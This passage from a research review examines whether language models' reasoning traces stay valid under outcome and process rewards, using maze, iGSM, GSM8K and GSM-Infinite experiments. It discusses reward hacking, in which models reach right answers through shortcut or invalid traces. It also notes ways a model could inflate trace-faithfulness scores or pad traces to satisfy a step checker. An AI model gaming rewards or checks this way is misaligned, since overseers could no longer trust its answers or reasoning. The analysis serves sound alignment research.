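| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| True | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3% on Wilson mazes. But training on plans alone did at least as well on four of the five maze types, so the swapped traces added nothing on those four. With true traces, every correct plan on the three loop-free types came with a valid trace.

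### What the outcome reward did

The researchers continued training the small models with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of the type each had learned from, sampling 16 responses per maze. The table shows how the two true-trace models' results changed on their own maze types. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all test mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace.

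| Model | GRPO checkpoint | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans | Correct plan and valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0 | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| Wilson | 70 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87.0% |
| Wilson | 140 | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| Random-wall caves | 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| Random-wall caves | 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| Random-wall caves | 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

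The cave model's validity fell for two reasons. By checkpoint 70, it was producing more valid traces than before, but many of the newly solved mazes came with invalid ones. After that, the number of valid traces fell while accuracy continued to rise. The Wilson model showed no such decline. The swapped models also improved, reaching 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on random-wall caves without producing any valid traces.

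No experiment isolates the cause of the difference. Mismatch errors fell from 6.7% to 3.8% of the cave model's responses across the five test sets. They should have risen if the cause was loops, which give a cave many correct plans and so let the model give one unrelated to its search. Parsing errors also fell, from 31.1% to 21.7%, while traces whose first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The traces became better formatted but left out or misplaced operations, which a reward that depends only on the plan does not penalise.

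Another possible explanation is that the models already behaved differently before GRPO, which can only reinforce responses that a model samples. Nearly all the Wilson model's correct plans came with valid traces, so rewarding correct plans also rewarded valid traces. About a fifth of the cave model's correct plans came with invalid traces. Models trained on partly swapped data allow a comparison on Wilson mazes alone.

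| Share of training traces swapped | Correct plans, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among correct plans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

Validity can therefore fall in mazes without loops as well. Its starting level does not determine whether it rises or falls either, since the first two models began less than four points apart. They differed in how often their training data paired an irrelevant trace with a correct plan. This suggests that an outcome reward strengthens whichever kind of trace most reliably precedes a correct plan. In random-wall caves, even before reinforcement, true traces gave 56.2% correct plans, against 89.1% for swapped ones. However, the cave model had not been trained on swapped traces, so this explanation for its drift remains a guess.

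The paper also reports only one reinforcement run per model, and validity varies between runs. A second cave model with different starting weights has a listed validity of 58.9% before any reinforcement. That row's figures are so close to the accuracies that they may be shares of all mazes, in which case the model's validity would be about 91%. Either way, changing the starting weights moved validity by at least ten points.

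### Why swapped traces fail in arithmetic

Swapped traces brought no such benefit in iGSM, where accuracy collapsed on longer problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because an unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer arithmetic problem requires more calculations in sequence. In their explanation, the model needs correct intermediate results in its trace once there are too many calculations to do internally.

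This explains the collapse in arithmetic but not the benefit in mazes, where the small Wilson model solved 10% without traces and 83% with irrelevant ones. The extra tokens may give the model more room to compute. Puduppully and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well as a written trace on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but not on serial reasoning. Alternatively, the traces may help only during training. Even a trace from another maze contains thousands of tokens about which cells are neighbours, and learning to predict them could teach a new model how grids work. The Qwen3-8B results fit the second explanation better. That model could already solve Wilson mazes after training on plans alone, and the extra tokens of a swapped trace didn't help it further.

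The answers also differ, because a model writes a maze plan cell by cell and can do some of the work while writing it, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. A fairer comparison would test swapped-trace models on longer maze searches, but the length experiment used only true traces. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B on depth-first mazes, which have long corridors. True traces added 21 points there and swapped traces added none, which is consistent with the content of a trace mattering more as the required search gets longer.

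### Whether to read traces as thought

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the maze results to argue that people should not assume traces show how a model reasons. They argue that traces need not have a readable meaning, though some may, and that a sensible-looking trace may just reflect the style of the training data. They exempt tool calls, which other software must be able to interpret. They also cite a study in which showing people a trace or its summary made them more likely to accept wrong answers, and they argue that trust should come from checking the solution.

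They propose thinking of a trace as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

Training finds such text, which need not make sense to a person. The idea is consistent with swapped traces, but a valid derivation can also satisfy the inequality, so the idea doesn't predict when a trace will be valid.

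Part of their case concerns trace length, which people often take as a measure of effort. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on Wilson mazes on 100 problems with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved five, and sometimes wrote until it ran out of space. On random-wall caves, none of which it solved, the length of its traces was unrelated to the length of the A* search (a rank correlation of 0.02), but on Wilson mazes the rank correlation was 0.98. These results are better evidence that the model fails outside its training data than that length is arbitrary. In large reasoning models, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that trace length followed fine details of problem structure, such as carrying in arithmetic, and did so more closely in larger models.

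The main dispute is whether the maze findings apply to such models. Researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. Some evidence from pretrained models does support Kambhampati and colleagues. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models and found that in most mismatches between the trace and the model's internal state, the answer was already settled but the trace still read like deliberation. This finding is about whether the trace affects the answer, not whether the reasoning in it is valid.

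*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) draws a different lesson from the same distinction. It recommends making traces valid and checking them mechanically where possible, instead of giving up on their content. The maze experiments do not test that recommendation, because they contain no process reward. The validator could supply one, for instance by basing it on the share of operations completed before the first error. Such a reward would favour valid traces directly, but it might reduce accuracy in the caves, where models trained on true traces found fewer correct plans than models trained on irrelevant ones.

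## Rewarding only answers: when the steps come out right

Process rewards need step labels or a step checker, so they are worth using only where they do better than a reward for the final answer alone. In the maze experiments, an outcome reward raised the share of valid traces on one type of maze and lowered it on another. Recent theory and experiments help explain why the results vary so much.

### The argument from averages

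The simplest argument for outcome rewards is that valid reasoning usually gives better answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of sampled traces that are valid, α the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an invalid trace. If α is greater than β and the groups are large, the average advantages are

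$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Valid traces therefore become more likely on average, although the reward never depends on a step.

On 20-operation iGSM problems, Puduppully and colleagues' clean model wrote valid traces 80% of the time. Valid traces led to the right answer in 96% of cases, compared with 32% for invalid ones. GRPO would give the valid traces an average advantage of +0.34 and the invalid ones −1.38.

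The argument's weakness is that β is an average over all invalid traces, which may include some that use a shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer.

| Kind of trace | Share of samples | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30% | 90% | +0.70 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 95% | +0.80 |
| Other invalid | 50% | 18% | −0.74 |

Invalid traces overall are right 40% of the time, so the theorem's condition holds and valid traces gain probability, but the shortcut gains more. As the other mistakes disappear, shortcuts make up a growing share of the invalid traces, until β exceeds α and the reward starts to make valid traces less likely. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail this way when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers.

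### Counting right answers with right reasoning

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction on competition maths, where a common measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. Earlier studies had found that a base model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version when K is large, which suggested that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model was reaching many of its correct answers through bad reasoning.

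Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if the answer and the reasoning are both right. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) If D of G sampled responses meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

For example, if five of ten responses have the right answer but only one of those has a valid trace, Pass@2 is 78% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

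They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, although the base model caught up on Pass@K. The gap was clearest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and not at all on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

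Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. It checked each trace several times, and Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Because a single mistaken approval among 1,024 responses can count as a success, they also reported results under a strict rule that required every check to approve the trace. The trained model still scored highly. Random errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a consistent bias toward the long, explicit style that RLVR tends to produce might. The judge had to mark incomplete reasoning as wrong, so a terse but sound solution from the base model could fail.

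Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. The share of right answers with approved reasoning rose from the first training steps, but more slowly than accuracy on hard problems. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. By then, the model could learn little more from the outcome reward on those questions.

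Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, studied much easier problems and drew a more cautious conclusion. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO and used GPT-4o to check reasoning traces for false premises, wrongly applied rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors. They call a trace coherent if it has none of these errors, and distinguish coherence from validity, which they could not verify. The trained model's traces were coherent on about 85% of the problems that it solved and the base model did not. On problems that both models solved, up to 96% of the trained model's traces were coherent, a higher share than the base model's.

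Samineni and colleagues argue that such gains do not prove that the reasoning is valid, and their figures are weak evidence even of coherence. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels only 57.8% of the time on a test set in which half the responses had no errors, so always answering "no error" would have scored 50%. The largest improvement they report, from 0% to 85%, is partly a result of their definition, because they count every trace with a wrong answer as incoherent.

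### How much data an outcome label costs

Another argument for outcome rewards is that step labels may not save much data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of n traces, each H steps long. Under process supervision it sees the reward for every step, and under outcome supervision only their sum. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm. For any policy, meaning any way of choosing steps, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order of

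$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contains that step in that situation. With everything else fixed, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many traces. The number of traces needed grows polynomially in H, not exponentially, which is what Jia and colleagues mean when they call outcome supervision "no more statistically difficult" than process supervision.

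If many traces pass through the same intermediate situation, fitting the rewards to the traces' totals limits how far errors within a trace can cancel. Overrating the first half of one trace could be offset by underrating the second half, but the same second half also follows many other first halves, and it cannot offset a different error in each.

The result depends on three assumptions: the true step rewards are among the candidates, the data covers the steps the policy might take, and the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. The second and third are doubtful for language models. A model's state includes everything it has written so far, so two traces that differ early never reach the same state later. Jia and colleagues note that, at the token level, covering every step therefore means covering every whole trace, which can take exponentially more data.

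One bad step makes a whole trace invalid, however many of the other steps are right. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out what happens without the original theorem's third assumption. It shows that even when the outcome is a sum, seeing only the total adds a factor of H that no algorithm can avoid. When success requires every step to be right, a learner may need on the order of 2^H traces for a task with H steps, even with good coverage. For example, if each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong option and the data comes from random guessing, about one trace in a million succeeds. All the others get a reward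 of zero, regardless of how many mistakes they contain.

Emadi reaches a similar conclusion for early steps. If later steps blur the difference between a good and a bad start, the outcome's information about a step is multiplied by a constant η < 1 for every step in between. In one of the paper's examples, with η = 0.85, 10,000 outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 47 places from the end. This range grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so ten times as many would add about 14 places.

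These are worst-case results about fixed datasets. In RLVR, the model keeps producing new traces and usually solves some problems from the start, so it is far from guessing at random. The theorems show that outcome rewards have no general guarantee on long tasks, but they don't imply that outcome rewards will fail on any particular one.

Jia and colleagues also prove that step labels derived from sampled continuations are safe to use as rewards when they measure how much each step changes the chance of success. Labels that estimate the chance of success itself, as Math-Shepherd's "soft" labels do, are not safe. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of success, a good step raises it to 90%, a padding step leaves it there and the final step makes it 100%. Adding up the chances after each step gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0, so the padding step adds 0.9 to the total reward. If the rewards are the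 changes instead, the total is 0.4 + 0 + 0.1, and padding adds nothing.

### When a right step pays

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask what an outcome reward does to each individual step. In their simplified language model, pretraining has already supplied a fixed set of skills, each of which would write a particular next token. Training only changes how often the model picks each skill at each position. For every skill and position they define the task-advantage ratio:

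$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{skill picked})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{skill not picked})}$$

On average, training makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If, at every position, ρ stays above 1 by a fixed margin for the right skill and below 1 for all the wrong ones, the model learns the intended trace. The number of updates this takes grows with the square of the trace's length.

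That count leaves out the sampling needed to find right answers, because the analysis resamples each problem until one appears. In Ren and Xie's all-or-nothing task, a right step has a large advantage, but a weak model could need an enormous number of attempts to succeed once.

The advantage can also be tiny. In a parity problem, the answer is the product of a hidden subset of inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. A model that uses the wrong subset still gets the right answer half the time, so a right decision about one input helps only if all the other decisions are right. With 20 inputs and a model that starts by choosing at random, a right decision about one input makes success only about 1.000002 times as likely as a wrong decision does.

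Barzilai and colleagues also give a two-step example in which training rewards the wrong step. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes an intermediate number and then an answer. The checker accepts three sequences of prompt, intermediate number and answer: 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. The intended method is to write 1 both times, which always works, whereas writing 2 both times works only when the prompt is 1.

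The model in this example cannot adapt its choice to the prompt, and writes 1 at each position with probability p. After an intermediate 1, it succeeds with probability p, by writing 1 again. After an intermediate 2, it succeeds only if it writes 2 again and the prompt is the right one, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The intended step, writing 1, is therefore the better choice only if p is above one third.

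| Initial chance of writing 1 | Accuracy at the start | Success after writing 1 | Success after writing 2 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The two models start with almost the same accuracy, but one learns the intended method and the other learns the wrong one. A base model's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict which method it will learn from an outcome reward.

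The choice of training problems matters as well as the base model. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of points. The model is given a starting point and has to name the end of the chain that point is on. The efficient method is to follow the chain one link at a time, but a model that wanders back and forth for a long time before reaching the right end gets the same reward.

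They prove that a very simple transformer learns the efficient method if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. If every problem starts far from the end, it learns almost nothing even after exponentially long training. On a long chain, an untrained model will almost certainly jump elsewhere before reaching the end, and it is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so taking the first link correctly makes almost no difference to the answer. On a short chain, taking the first link correctly makes a large difference, so the model can learn to follow links there and use the same skill on long chains.

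The proof assumes the model starts with a slight preference for moving forwards, but the effect also appeared in a pretrained model. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

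On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, a language model checked 100 of the trained model's correct solutions and classified 98 as tracing the chain back from the target and then computing the values in order. This is the best evidence so far that an outcome reward can produce orderly steps, although almost no other approach solves this version of the task.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

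On many tasks, a model can reach the answer without its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how RLVR changes this on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles with programs that score the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task and compared two properties of its traces before and after training.

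Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately and record the probability it gives to its original answer. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after the full trace, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give that answer before it wrote anything.

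Sufficiency measures whether the trace alone determines an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts produce the same answer and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests validity, since a clear but false derivation can score highly on both.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and traces that scored low before training rarely improved. On matrix-manipulation puzzles, for instance, accuracy could rise while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices.

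To see whether the traces helped, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model with traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the one without. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This supports the interpretation that the model doesn't need the traces that score low. It also explains why the outcome reward didn't improve them, since right steps lead to no more reward than wrong ones when the answer doesn't depend on the steps.

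However, the causal score can be low even when a model uses its trace. If the model finds the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it, most of the cuts change nothing.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One is to fine-tune the model, before RLVR, on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They tried this on eight tasks where both scores had been near zero.

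| Expert traces | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to 50–63% with the larger sets. The expert traces gave the model a usable method, which the outcome reward could strengthen.

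The second remedy adds one of the two scores to the outcome reward. Training on either score generally also raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored traces with any restatement of the question removed. The gains remained. They describe no similar test for causal importance, which a model could raise by putting filler before the decisive calculation, so that more of the cuts come before the answer is settled.

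### Training after corrupted traces

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested whether bad traces do lasting harm, using GSM8K and a small open model, OLMo-2-1B. They planted six types of error in the human-written solutions, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, and carried each error through the later calculations. Across 361 training sets, they varied the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. They fine-tuned a model on each set and then applied GRPO with an outcome reward.

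| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong sums | not given | 69.30% |
| None | not given | 35.00% |

For these figures, the model had two attempts per problem. The eight wrong sums were three-line examples, such as one stating that 655 + 115 is 26. They led to better results than thousands of correct solutions did. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model the form of a solution, and that the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

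The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because they measured only answers. In mazes, GRPO sometimes raised accuracy while the traces became less valid. On GSM8K, the eight wrong sums may have helped largely by showing the model how to present an answer. The scoring program accepted an answer only after a particular marker, and the model without fine-tuning wrote badly formatted traces, yet it solved 80.1% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each.

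Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a related model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, at 13 points during RLVR. They planted arithmetic errors in problems the model had solved and trained probes to detect the errors from its activations. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every point, with no clear trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

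Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed how the model produces its answers but not how it represents errors. However, there was little improvement to explain, since accuracy on the first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first version they examined had also already trained for 200 steps, whereas in Wen and colleagues' run, on a larger model and harder problems, reasoning improved noticeably within the first 20. The flat probe scores are consistent with the view that RLVR mostly selects among abilities the model already has, but they come from one model on one easy benchmark.

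### When an outcome reward is enough

If only the answer matters, an outcome reward is often enough, provided the model sometimes succeeds and the training problems include easy ones. It also produces valid steps only if invalid methods seldom give right answers and the model needs its trace to solve the problem. The chain task meets both conditions. In many of the Reasoning Gym tasks, the model doesn't need its trace, and in long mazes with many routes, invalid methods may often give right answers.

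On a generated task, a team can check these conditions before training. It can sample traces from the base model, run the step checker on them and compare how often valid and invalid traces end in the right answer. It should do this separately for each common type of error, since a shortcut that often reaches the right answer may not show up in the overall average. The team can then train the model to answer without a trace to see whether the steps are necessary.

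A fair test of a process reward also needs a strong outcome-only baseline. Eight wrong sums nearly doubled accuracy on GSM8K, and adding easier problems raised accuracy by 43 points on the equation task. If an experiment introduces a process reward together with a new format or easier problems, researchers could credit the process reward with gains that an outcome reward would have produced under the same conditions.

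## Arithmetic with a reward for each verified step

When invalid traces can earn an outcome reward, an obvious remedy is to have a program check the steps and reward the correct ones too. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University tested this directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, published in December 2025. They trained a small model on generated word problems, using several rewards that gave different weight to the steps.

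### How GSM-Infinite builds a problem

The problems come from the generator in *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which was built to test language models on problems of any length and difficulty. Much of its design comes from iGSM, including the random dependency graph, but its problems are about animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals. It uses ordinary arithmetic instead of iGSM's arithmetic modulo 23, so two unrelated quantities should have the same value less often.

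Both generators leave some links for the solver to infer, such as the fact that a zoo's total is the sum of its animals. In iGSM the parts always come before the total, so the implied operations are only additions and multiplications. Zhou and colleagues added a reverse mode, which works out every value, then hides one of the starting numbers and gives a total instead. In one such problem, a city has 22 schools. The solver works out that 16 are medical schools and that there are two more elementary schools than high schools. If x is the number of high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x is 2.

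### Scoring a trace against the reference graph

Zhang, Neubig and Yue use a parser that splits a written solution into steps of the form "Define … as …". For each step, it records the quantity defined, the earlier quantities used and the resulting number. Together these make up a predicted graph, which the checker compares with the generator's own. A quantity in the reference graph scores 1 if the trace defines it from exactly the same inputs and gets the same value, and 0 otherwise. Process accuracy is the average of these scores:

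$$R_{\text{pv}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} s(v)$$

V is the set of quantities in the reference graph and s(v) is the score for quantity v.

Checking each step's value against the known value is a form of reference matching. A model that makes an early error also loses the reward for later quantities that inherit it, but the steps can come in any workable order. Comparing values also catches most cases in which a model applies the wrong operation to the right inputs. Puduppully and colleagues' checker for iGSM accepts such steps.

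The parser may miss some arithmetic errors. It determines a step's value by evaluating the last arithmetic expression it can compute. If it works as described, it would assign the value 11 to a step ending in "6 + 5 = 12" and pass it, though a later step that used the 12 would fail.

### The mixed and strict rewards

The mixed reward is a weighted sum of the outcome reward and process accuracy:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{pv}}$$

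The weight α sets how much the answer counts. The strict reward is 1 if the answer is right and process accuracy is 1, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose South Zoo has 4 lions and 2 more elephants than lions. North Zoo has 5 elephants, and as many lions as South Zoo has elephants. How many animals does North Zoo have? The table shows the scores for two responses, with α set to 0.2.

| Quantity | Reference | Response A | Response B |
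|---|---|---|---|
| Lions in South Zoo | 4 | 4 (match) | 4 (match) |
| Elephants in South Zoo | 4 + 2 = 6 | Missing (no match) | 4 + 2 = 6 (match) |
| Lions in North Zoo | Same as South Zoo's elephants, 6 | South Zoo's lions + 2 = 6 (no match) | Same as South Zoo's elephants, 6 (match) |
| Elephants in North Zoo | 5 | 5 (match) | 5 (match) |
| Animals in North Zoo | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 (match) | Adds South Zoo's lions, 6 + 4 = 10 (no match) |
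| Outcome reward | | 1 | 0 |
| Process accuracy | | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Mixed reward | | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 | 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Strict reward | | 0 | 0 |

The mixed reward gives the two responses nearly the same score because, at this weight, a correct final answer adds only as much as 1.25 correct steps. A response that got all five steps right but stated the wrong answer would receive 0.8, more than either of these responses.

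Response A also contains no mistake. It combines two sentences of the problem into one step, as many people would, which lowers its process accuracy by two fifths. The strict reward is the same for this response as for one that reached 11 by luck. Both rewards therefore train the model to break a problem down the way the generator does, as well as to reason correctly.

Despite the process term, each formula produces a single number for the whole response. Ordinary GRPO then gives every token in that response the same advantage, so training also reinforces the bad steps in a good response.

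### The experiment

The model had 100 million parameters and started from random weights. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, counted as links in the dependency graph. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the hardest tests used problems with 15 to 20.

This choice of training problems makes the baseline strong. With 128 attempts, the pretrained model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. In another experiment in the paper, the reward rose well when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but levelled off when it trained on much easier or harder ones.

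Including the process term raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that a weight of 0.2 on the outcome best balanced right answers with consistent reasoning, and they report further improvement with the strict reward. They also charted structural errors, or mismatches between the trace's graph and the reference, for each reward mix. They report that process verification reduced these errors but give no figures for the individual mixes in the text.

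*Reproduction logbook*, an entry in the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge, gives figures for the hardest problems. It lists a "shortcut rate" of 46% under the outcome reward, and of 38% and 25% under two process-aware rewards. It also lists pass@128 as falling from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7%, and on that basis declares the paper's claim about process rewards false. But these pass@128 figures contradict the reported 4-point gain in pass@1. A model with that gain must succeed at least 4% of the time on one attempt, and it cannot do worse with 128. The people who compiled the logbook trained no models, so a misread table or chart seems more likely than a collapse in performance. They may also have misread the shortcut rates.

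More frequent feedback cannot explain the strict reward's gain, because the strict reward gives the model less feedback than the outcome reward does. It accepts only some of the responses that the outcome reward would accept, and no others. If each response has a 5% chance of passing, a group of six contains a success only about 26% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. The model may have benefited because right answers with bad traces were no longer rewarded, but there is a less interesting explanation.

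### Training and testing with one checker

Every pass@k figure in the paper counts a response as correct only if its answer is right and its process accuracy is 1. The strict reward has the same condition, so a model's average strict reward on the test problems is its pass@1. The strict reward therefore trained the model directly on the test criterion, and the mixed rewards trained it on something close to it, while the outcome reward depended only on the answer. So some advantage for the process-aware rewards was to be expected even if they did not improve the model's ability to find right answers.

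Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that process rewards reduce reward hacking, by which they mean reaching right answers through shortcuts or invalid reasoning. Testing that conclusion also requires knowing how often each model's answer is right regardless of the trace, and what share of those right answers fail the step check. The paper's text gives neither number. The invented figures below show why a gain of 5 points in pass@1 cannot replace them.

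| Model | Right answers | Right answers that pass the step check | Share of right answers that fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Process reward, better traces only | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| Process reward, more right answers only | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Process reward, better traces but fewer right answers | 30% | 25% | 17% |

All three process-trained models gain the same 5 points, but one produces invalid traces for right answers as often as before, and another has become worse at the task itself. The reported drop in structural errors makes it less likely that the traces stayed the same, but it was measured with the same parser and reference graph. A model that stopped merging steps, as Response A does, would also show fewer structural errors without reasoning any better.

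Using one checker for both purposes is still less worrying than using a PRM for both, because a model can learn to fool a PRM. To pass this checker on a new problem, a trace must contain the reference quantities with the right inputs and values, and a model can hardly do that by writing persuasively. The test problems were also longer than the training problems. The gain is therefore probably a real increase in complete derivations, though it does not show how many right answers the model would have found without them.

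However, a trace can pass the check and still contain invalid steps. The paper's appendix states that extra quantities do not affect process accuracy. It describes them as "redundant but compatible", but the formula does not test compatibility. A trace could add that North Zoo has 40 monkeys, which the problem never mentions, and still receive full marks if it did not use that number later.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained against learned process rewards produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Here, the score is an average over a fixed set of quantities and cannot exceed 1, so a model cannot keep gaining reward by adding steps. But when it is unclear which quantities are needed, the reward still favors computing all of them, since an extra step may match the reference and cannot directly lower the score.

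### How far the result carries

A gain of 4 to 5 points is also small for an experiment of this kind, since two runs of the same recipe on iGSM differed by ten points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe no repeated runs. They report that process information helped consistently across reward mixes and test settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the gain, but repeated runs would be needed to measure its size.

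Before reinforcement learning, the model had also been trained only on generated problems with correct solutions. It therefore already tended strongly to write derivations in the generator's format, and the process reward only had to preserve and extend that tendency. A model pretrained on ordinary text can solve a problem in many more ways, so a reward tied to one way of dividing the problem into steps could reject valid methods far more often. The experiment suggests that process rewards modestly help small models on arithmetic with a known dependency graph. It gives little guidance on the size, or even the direction, of the effect for large models or other kinds of reasoning.

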